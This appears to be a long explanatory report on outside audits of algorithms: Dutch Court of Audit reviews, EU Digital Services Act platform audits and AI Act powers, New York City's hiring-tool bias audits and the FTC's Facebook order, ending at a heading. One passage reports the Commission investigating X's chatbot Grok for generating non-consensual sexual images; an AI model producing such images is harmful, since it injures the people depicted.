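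The Staatsblad (2022), the Dutch official gazette, published an Act to extend audit offices' powers to purchases of goods and services used for a public task. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for municipal and provincial audit offices, but it also amended the Government Accounts Act. In British value-for-money studies, the auditor's right of access under the National Audit Act 1983 covers only documents that the audited body holds or controls. The auditor can see a supplier's own test files only if the audited body has a claim to them, for instance under its contract.

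The Court recommended that public bodies settle the matter when they buy the software, by putting the algorithm's purpose and risks into the agreement with the supplier, and then keep checking that the supplier complies. This would help the auditor, but mainly the agency, which has to answer for the software every day and not only during an audit. The migration directorate had the same problem as the one found with the passport photo checker, and the government told parliament that several ministries and agencies outsource the development of algorithms.

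### What the ministries did

The state secretary for digitalisation, who coordinates digital policy across the government, promised to work with the ministries on the shortcomings. Because this would take time, she asked them to have their own information and privacy officers examine whether the six algorithms could responsibly stay in use. The officers' assessments satisfied her that they could, so the decision to keep using them relied on assurances from within the organisations that had failed the outside audit.

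Several of those organisations disputed the findings. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask them to deal with the risks. When a parliamentary committee raised this, the justice minister denied that the police had been dismissive and said they were working on every point. The minister said that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and that most of the lower ratings were for measures the police had taken but not recorded well enough.

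Some of this criticism is reasonable, because poor paperwork does not prove that an algorithm harms anyone. But an auditor who accepts unrecorded safeguards must rely on what the people being audited say. The migration directorate made a more substantive objection: it saw no reason to class a simple search tool as high-impact or suspect it of bias, since the tool only estimates how closely a person's details match an existing record, and officials make the judgement. The directorate still accepted that outsourcing did not relieve it of responsibility, and promised an impact analysis.

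In October 2022, ministers had mostly plans to report. They were preparing a common framework for using algorithms, a compulsory public register and a new supervisor. They could not tell parliament how many algorithms made decisions automatically, or whether any learned from data. In June 2023, members of parliament asked the Court what percentage of government algorithms fell short of its criteria. The Court replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2023) that it could not estimate this, because there was no central overview and the register still had few entries.

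### Later audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit then tried to build an overview of government AI systems itself. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were still experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and only 5% appeared in the public register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

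All 70 organisations replied, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the full Dutch report. That is a good result for a right to ask, since voluntary surveys rarely get a reply from everyone. But the organisations supplied the figures themselves, and a ministry cannot report an AI system it does not know it has.

In 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer examined the police again. Its annual audit of the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, covers iTrechter, an algorithm that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. The auditors looked at how a police team uses it on main transport routes such as motorways. When a passing vehicle matches a profile, the system produces a "hit" and officers decide whether to follow it up. They must also observe other suspicious behaviour before they can use their police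 powers.

The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile before use, no profile may run for more than a year, and the team often discusses and adjusts its profiles. This was a better result than in 2022, when the Court examined a different algorithm, the crime-prediction system, which failed in several areas.

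In 2022 the police had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for the crime-prediction system, and in 2026 they had none for iTrechter either, even though the law required one. They had not properly justified the data they used for some profiles, and their procedure did not cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking pattern mostly catches one group. The software was out of date, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years. They also could not properly show the auditors that all the IT systems behind it were secure.

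The team did not track what its hits led to, so the Court could not establish how many hits officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. The police consider such software very valuable, but neither they nor the Court could support that with figures for these profiles. The police also could not say how often the system led them to stop people who had done nothing wrong.

### What parliament can do with a finding

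The Court publishes its reports, and its president presents the annual audits to the lower house. Algorithms compete for attention there with everything else the government did that year. The NL Times (2026) report on that year's presentation covered defence contracts and long waits for disability assessments. The justice minister discussed algorithms only in an appendix to the letter of reply.

In written questions to the Court about iTrechter, the Tweede Kamer asked whether anyone checked the system for discriminatory bias, how many profiles lacked a proper justification, and what reason the police had given for not providing information about its security. Citizens could hardly have asked such specific questions without the audit, because they would not have known that there was a gap.

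The Court mostly makes recommendations, but it can also lodge a formal objection to a ministry's financial management, operations or accounts (Ministerie van Financiën, *Bezwaarprocedures van de Algemene Rekenkamer*, 2019). One ground for objection is that the ministry committed, spent or received money unlawfully. That ground suits an improper payment better than an algorithm nobody has checked for bias, which may break no rule about money.

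Parliament has stronger means of enforcement, but ministers do not always comply. In June 2025 the lower house attached conditions to its approval of the justice ministry's accounts for 2024. One required the minister to explain concretely, in the next budget, how crime victims would get the information they are legally entitled to. The Court found in 2026 that the minister had sent only an update on the process. Although this case did not concern an algorithm, findings about algorithms go to the same house, which would have to enforce them by the same means.

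Switching off an algorithm can also require more staff or delay services. The enterprise agency used its risk model to handle 722,000 applications and requests under the pandemic grant scheme, which paid out more than €8 billion. The government estimated that, without the model, the agency would have needed over 400 extra specialist staff during the busiest weeks to work as fast. The Court had found fault with how the agency protected the model, but if parliament had ordered the agency to stop using it, parliament would have had to explain to businesses why their grants were delayed.

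## Yearly outside audits of large online platforms in the European Union

State audit offices question public bodies, but private companies own much of the software that determines what people see and buy online. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, the largest online platforms must hire an outside firm every year to check whether they comply with the law, and they must answer the firm's questions. Two full rounds of audit reports and part of a third are now public.

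### The duty to answer

The audits cover "very large" platforms and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates a service as very large when at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month, about a tenth of the population. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search, Wikipedia, the marketplace AliExpress and several pornography sites.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces, requires the company behind a large online platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets all its duties under the DSA's third chapter, from publishing a contact address to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to elections, and any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access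 to "all relevant data and premises" and answer "oral or written questions". It may not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit.

This is the right to ask that Loi and Spielkamp considered essential. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) spells it out in detailed rules for these audits. Before the auditor starts testing, the company must hand over descriptions of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and explanations of the relevant algorithms. It must then give the auditor access to its data, testing environments, staff and subcontractors without undue delay. It must also help the auditor obtain information held by contractors, the kind of information missing from the Dutch audit of the passport photo checker.

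The company chooses and pays the audit firm, but the firm must have no conflict of interest. It cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

### How the auditor reaches a conclusion

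The company and the auditor sign a contract that lists every obligation to check, the timetable, the auditor's contacts for data, and a procedure for resolving disputes, which the European Commission leaves them to design. They must attach the contract to the audit report. A British company auditor whose request is refused can ask a court for an injunction, but the EU rules for these audits contain no such remedy. The auditor's main recourse is to explain in its report what it could not audit and why.

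The auditor must next estimate the *audit risk*, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It combines inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. A video app popular with teenagers has a high inherent risk of exposing minors to harm. If its age checks are weak, control risk is also high, because the company may not notice or correct its own failures. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss something, for example because it looked at too few accounts. The auditor must choose methods that reduce the audit risk enough to give *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence.

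For every obligation, the auditor must test the company's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance. It must test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts about the information it has received or considers such tests necessary. The regulation suggests simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and attempts to make the system fail. Staff answers count as evidence, but the auditor must judge their reliability with professional scepticism.

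The auditor then gives one of three conclusions on each obligation. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks the company supplies. The auditor can criticise them, but the company can still influence the audit in advance by setting easy benchmarks.

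### What a false answer costs

Article 37 requires answers but does not explicitly require them to be true, and it sets no separate penalty for lying. The European Commission's regulation defines a "misstatement" as an intentional or unintentional omission, misrepresentation or error, including one in a testing environment that the company provides. However, it treats misstatements as a risk for the auditor to manage, not as an offence.

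The Commission could still argue that a company had undermined the audit by lying and had therefore broken Article 37. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Article 74 separately allows a fine of up to 1% of turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to the Commission's own request for information, even if the company was only negligent.

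The maximum penalty is therefore higher for deceiving the auditor, but the case is harder to bring. The Commission would have to learn of a lie told in a private interview and then prove that the lie undermined the audit. When the Commission asks the question itself, it has the reply on file and needs to show only that the reply was wrong and that the company was at least careless.

The company pays these fines. An engineer who lies to the auditor does not personally break Article 37, whereas a British employee who lies to a financial auditor can go to prison for up to two years.

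Managers may also sign a statement for the auditor. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an accounting firm's audit of the social network, X declares that the information in its management statement is "true, correct, and complete in material respects". The statement is less than two pages long and mostly lists X's responsibilities. The declaration does not cover what X's staff told the auditors in interviews.

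### Three rounds of audits

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), a review from the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. FTI Consulting audited X. In the second round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

The figures below for the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is one of the auditors, but anyone can check its count against the published reports.

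| Round | Reports | Overall opinions | Conclusions on individual obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 negative, none fully positive | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 negative, 1 positive, 1 positive with comments, 2 with no opinion | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |
| 2026 | Still appearing on 1 December | No count yet | No count yet |

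Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because a platform that sends some notices late gets the same "negative" as one that fails to protect children. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful. In 2025, the rule companies most often failed requires them to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to contest the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this rule in 43% of the reports.

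Some of the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is probably progress, but the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In 2024, X received negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced systemic risks. Its new auditor did not test those obligations in 2025, so that year's count excludes them even though X had not passed them.

In 2025, only Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, because the Commission was investigating their compliance with so many obligations. The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion. Wikipedia had been the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. The marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to undergo audits, but had not published a report by December 2025.

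*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third-round reports on 1 December, when some were still missing. It describes one clear disagreement between a company and its auditor. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, the auditor Pornhub chose and paid, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

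### X's advertising archive

Article 39 of the DSA requires platforms to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they have shown, so that researchers and regulators can look for scams and other illegal advertising. People must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once and retrieve its data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) describes how the auditors checked whether X had met these requirements.

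X first gave the auditors written statements, replies to a list of questions and internal documents, and the auditors interviewed the staff responsible. The auditors then tried the archive themselves. They could download a file of results by entering an advertiser's account name, one EU country and a range of dates, but the search failed if the name did not match.

The API test also failed. The auditors received an error message that their account lacked access, although they had every account level X offered. They wrote that they could not reach reasonable assurance about the API.

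The auditors nevertheless concluded "positive with comments". The law requires a working API as well as a search page, so not having one is a breach rather than something to improve. The auditors recommended more flexible searches and a smaller download file, but their formal recommendations did not mention the API. In the part of the report for elements they could not audit, they wrote "Not Applicable". On a related rule about recording advertisements that X had removed, they wrote that they "must find the solution non-compliant based on fact" but again chose "positive with comments".

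A company has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must give reasons if it rejects any. X said in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that it had repaired a faulty contact page but would not change its advertising archive. The Commission was already investigating the archive, and X argued that the Commission might disagree with the auditor.

X cited the positive audit conclusion in its defence before the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) explains that the audits inform its supervision but that it does not have to accept them "at face-value". The Commission then cited parts of the audit against X, namely the failed API test and the auditors' remark that searching the archive was too difficult for an average user.

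The Commission also did more testing than the auditors had reported. It found that X deliberately delayed search results by 200 seconds, though the system could deliver them in 15. The API still did not work when the Commission tried it again in February 2025. The Commission also relied on a study by a French researcher, who randomly sampled 250 advertisements that X had shown to users and found only 58% of them in the archive's search results. The archive also lacked the content of the advertisements. FTI Consulting had given X a positive conclusion on that point, after reporting that it had checked every item the law requires.

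The auditors had also seen no evidence that X unreasonably refused researchers access to public data, and gave it a positive conclusion on that duty. The Commission found that X had breached that duty too. One of its objections was that X banned eligible researchers from collecting the data independently, a ban that can expose them to legal risk.

The Commission fined X €120 million for these two breaches and for misleading users with its blue "verified" checkmarks. X had 90 working days to correct its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

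The Commission opened this case in December 2023, before the auditors began work, so the audit did not start it. The audit was useful because it recorded a failed test. The auditors' verdict helped X's defence, and the Commission could overcome it only because the report also described what the auditors had tried.

### What the auditors could not see

FTI Consulting disclosed several limits on its work, including that X had held back information it considered commercially or legally privileged, which reduced the evidence in some areas. Article 37 contains no express exception for either kind of information, but it requires the auditor to keep what it learns confidential. The report also leaves out any obligation for which the auditors had too little evidence to reach a view.

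In one part of the audit, X did not make enough of its experts available, and the auditors cut back their planned tests. They were checking whether users could turn off profiling in the systems that select posts for them. One of those systems had no such option. X told the auditors that a fix was coming and released it on 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audited period ended. The auditors saw the new option in operation but did not have time to test it properly. They still gave a positive conclusion with comments.

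Albert notes that X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but did not give the auditors that assessment. This looks like a breach of Article 37, which requires platforms to give auditors what they need. The Commission's December 2025 fine did not cover this omission.

### Auditors who withhold their opinion

Many auditors decline to give a conclusion on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the company over it. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round of audits, auditors withheld their opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

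FTI Consulting did not follow this advice when it audited X. It gave negative conclusions on two of the systemic risk obligations. It found, for example, that X treated its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people only as a safety measure, and did not consider whether leaving those posts online created risks. X rejected the recommendations, again because of the open investigation, and hired BDO for the following year.

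BDO did not test the ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, which included those on systemic risks and the advertising archive. It said it had too little documentation of the reasons for the investigation to design its tests. For 14 other provisions, it checked only how X had designed its procedures, because no relevant event had occurred during the audited period. BDO called its overall opinion "negative" without concluding that X had broken any obligation, although the delegated regulation requires at least one such conclusion for a negative opinion. Because both overall opinions on X were negative, they do not show how the findings changed between the two audits.

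Albert infers that X replaced an inconvenient auditor with one that it could expect to stay silent. Changing auditors is lawful, and other EU rules sometimes require it to protect independence, so the switch does not prove that motive. As a result of the switch, however, X's auditor said nothing about the matters on which the Commission most suspected a breach.

The auditors' justification for withholding opinions is weak. An auditor never has all the evidence, which is why the law requires reasonable assurance, not certainty. Under the regulation, auditors must also gather more evidence when outside indications point to a risk, and an official investigation seems to be a strong indication. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether the law allows auditors to withhold opinions for this reason. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December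 2025.

Albert's second criticism applies even when there is no investigation. In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether companies had written down their procedures for handling systemic risks, rather than whether the procedures worked. The DSA requires an extra risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. None identified a feature that lacked a required assessment.

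Auditors reply that the law gives them little to measure against. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risks to broad and subjective interpretation of the rules, and says more guidance is needed. The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write. The Commission has also asked for evidence for a wider evaluation of the law (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

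### From the report to the public

The company sends the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator without undue delay, and must publish it within three months of receiving it. BDO's report on X covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO adopted it on 1 September 2025, according to X (2025), and it became public in late November, when some of the conduct it covered was 15 months old.

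Companies may remove confidential information before publication. The public copy of FTI Consulting's report omits the audit team's names, and the firm did not attach the documents proving its expertise because the public could have read them. Albert notes that researchers have repeatedly struggled to determine which methods and evidence the auditors relied on.

Scott and Jahangir describe the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of them, with an AI assistant that answers questions and cites the original pages. The library makes companies easier to compare, but it cannot supply information that an auditor left out.

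BDO also states that, as far as the law permits, it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X for its report. A user of X who relied on the report would start with a weaker legal claim than Wirecard's investors, because BDO expressly intends the report only for X and the regulators.

The public therefore depends mainly on the Commission to act. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. KPMG attributes the investigations to the companies' answers to the Commission's own questions, not to the audits. The Commission had closed three of the investigations by then, one with the fine on X and two with binding promises from the companies. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

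### ChatGPT and other chatbots

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, is now subject to these audits. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added it to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026. The Commission added the gaming platform Roblox and the discussion site Reddit at the same time.

No audit of ChatGPT under the DSA exists yet. The first will cover a period starting in December 2026, four months after the Commission's notice to OpenAI. The auditor then has up to a year to complete its report, and OpenAI has three more months to publish it, so the public may not see it until early 2028. OpenAI will be legally required to answer the auditor's questions and give it access to relevant data and staff.

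An audit can also cover chatbots inside other platforms. Under the European Commission's regulation, auditors who examine chat functions based on large language models are to start with the company's own controls. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok generated without the consent of the people shown. Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 risk assessment discussed such images mostly as a problem with content made elsewhere. An auditor could ask X why, but will not do so if the auditor again declines to examine anything under investigation.

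### When the Commission asks the questions itself

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not require companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit. Instead, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information directly from the company. If the answers are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and require the company to give access to the model, including its source code.

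Under Article 101, a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to its model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All three articles took effect on 2 August 2026 under the timetable in the 2024 law.

Experts whom the Commission appoints under the AI Act do not need to please the company to keep their work, and the Commission cannot use its own investigation as a reason to withhold judgement. But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and it may lack the staff or the political will to do so often. A DSA audit takes place every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach, and the company must publish the result. Under the AI Act, the Commission could go a year without questioning a particular model provider, and the public would have no audit report.

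OpenAI is now subject to both systems. An auditor it chooses will question it about ChatGPT as a service, and the Commission can question it about the underlying model.

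## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City requires a yearly outside audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Unlike the EU's rules for yearly audits of its largest online platforms, the city's law doesn't require anyone to answer the auditor's questions. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and few have published an audit.

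### Which tools and employers the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. A program that rates CVs can qualify, but a spreadsheet or junk email filter does not.

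The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in a rule that took effect in July 2023. An employer meets the definition if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. If two banks buy the same CV-rating program, but one gives the rating more weight than the interview and the other weighs them equally, only the first needs an audit.

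A covered employer may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, along with the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

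The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost up to $546,500, plus fines for missing notices.

### An auditor with no right to ask

An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. Unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, the city's rule does not cover other services the auditor previously sold the company. It also does not require auditors to be licensed.

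Neither the law nor the 2023 rule obliges the employer or the vendor to answer the auditor's questions, make staff available or hand over documents, and neither sets a penalty for misleading the auditor. The closest provision allows an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. This gives employers some reason to share their records, because they cannot lawfully use the tool without a valid audit. But once the auditor has enough figures for the required calculations, the employer does not have to answer any other questions.

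The vendor is under even less pressure. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, quote the city's guidance that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". They explain that the city could not easily regulate software companies based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence it should collect. An auditor's contract with the employer could include a right to ask questions, but it would not bind the vendor.

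### The impact ratio

The required audit is mostly one calculation. The auditor works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants had the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

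American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

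Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to such a group. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90, so there is good statistical reason to give the 0.79 little weight. If the auditor leaves the ratio out, the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, but readers have to calculate the ratio themselves.

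Missing data are a bigger problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which employers and vendors published in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers tested how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected all or none of them.

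The city's example has 250 unidentified applicants. If they were all Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 out of 640, and its ratio to the rate for white applicants would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. In the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

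### What the ratio cannot answer

The ratio does not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job, since even a lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The ratio also does not explain why a gap exists. A tool might select fewer women because it marks down career breaks, but an auditor would have to question the engineers or test the tool to find that out. The required ratios do not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and they do not compare the tool with human recruiters, who might be more biased.

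Comparing how often each group scores above the median can miss disparities in who a scoring tool selects. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone who gets an interview is a man. An auditor would need to ask where the employer sets its cut-off.

Readers often cannot tell whose applicants the figures describe. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that different companies had published for HireVue's tools, and thought that JetBlue, Pfizer and others had probably reported some of the same underlying analyses. This is lawful because the city lets employers pool their data for an audit, but JetBlue's applicants may learn little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

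Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Such figures don't show how the tool treats real applicants.

### How auditors obtained their data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, including people who had conducted the audits. Many had trouble getting data. Vendors worried about exposing their products or sensitive information, and two interviewees said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said they had to be aggressive to get the data.

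The same auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results", because the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, but denied ever doing this. Another interviewee described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men. Some auditors guessed race and sex from people's names, which Groves and colleagues say the city prohibits.

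Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit and argued that this department was independent of the one that used the tool. The final rule appears to prohibit this, since it does not allow the auditor to work for the employer.

The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. Auditors also have a commercial reason to want stronger powers. But their admissions about guesswork and easy manipulation are more believable because they reflect badly on the auditors' own trade.

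### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

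The lack of a published audit does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without one may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have published the audit where nobody can find it, or paid for one and kept it secret. It may also have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which depends on how much weight its recruiters give the output, something outsiders cannot see. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the public cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover.

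Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may be right. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

The published audits may overrepresent good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves's team that many tools on the market fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor result has a reason to withhold it, because publication could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fine.

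Gerchick and colleagues later examined a larger collection of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%. The later study shows that employers and vendors publish some unfavourable results, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. Together, these changes would let the city check a public register instead of guessing how each employer weighs a score.

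### What the law has achieved

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the audits made public some figures that employers and vendors previously had little reason to publish. Because the law prescribes one formula, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the results into an open dataset and identify errors. In 54% of the audits, for example, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compared every group with the most selected one.

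Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits got clients to document their systems and made staff feel entitled to a say in how the company uses AI. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

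These are real gains in information, but they do not show that hiring became fairer. An employer that stops using a biased tool may go back to recruiters who are just as biased, and nobody has to publish impact ratios for the recruiters' decisions.

### The state's review and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who heads the state's audit office, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

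The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

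The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and tells clients to inventory their automated employment tools.

WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department subpoenaed employers that have published no audit, it could make them disclose which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. Private auditors cannot demand those answers, and an employer that considers itself exempt never hires an auditor.

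## Outside reviewers imposed on Facebook and Meta

An agency that settles a case with a single company can tailor the audit to the alleged conduct, whereas New York City had to write one audit rule for every employer. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has accepted two such tailored audits in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has required outside checks of the company's privacy practices since 2012. In 2022 the Justice Department added checks on how it shows housing advertisements. The privacy audit's terms were broad at first, while the housing audit's terms were mostly percentages.

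### The 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook denied this but accepted a 20-year order. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to examine the programme, first after six months and then every two years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to an FTC official's approval.

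The order largely fixed the assessor's conclusion in advance. Each report had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were appropriate, and "certify" that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The order gave no instructions for an assessor who found that the controls did not work. The clause on assessments also did not require Facebook to answer the assessor's questions, or to answer them truthfully. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but it kept the later ones and had to produce them only if the FTC asked.

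### What PwC tested

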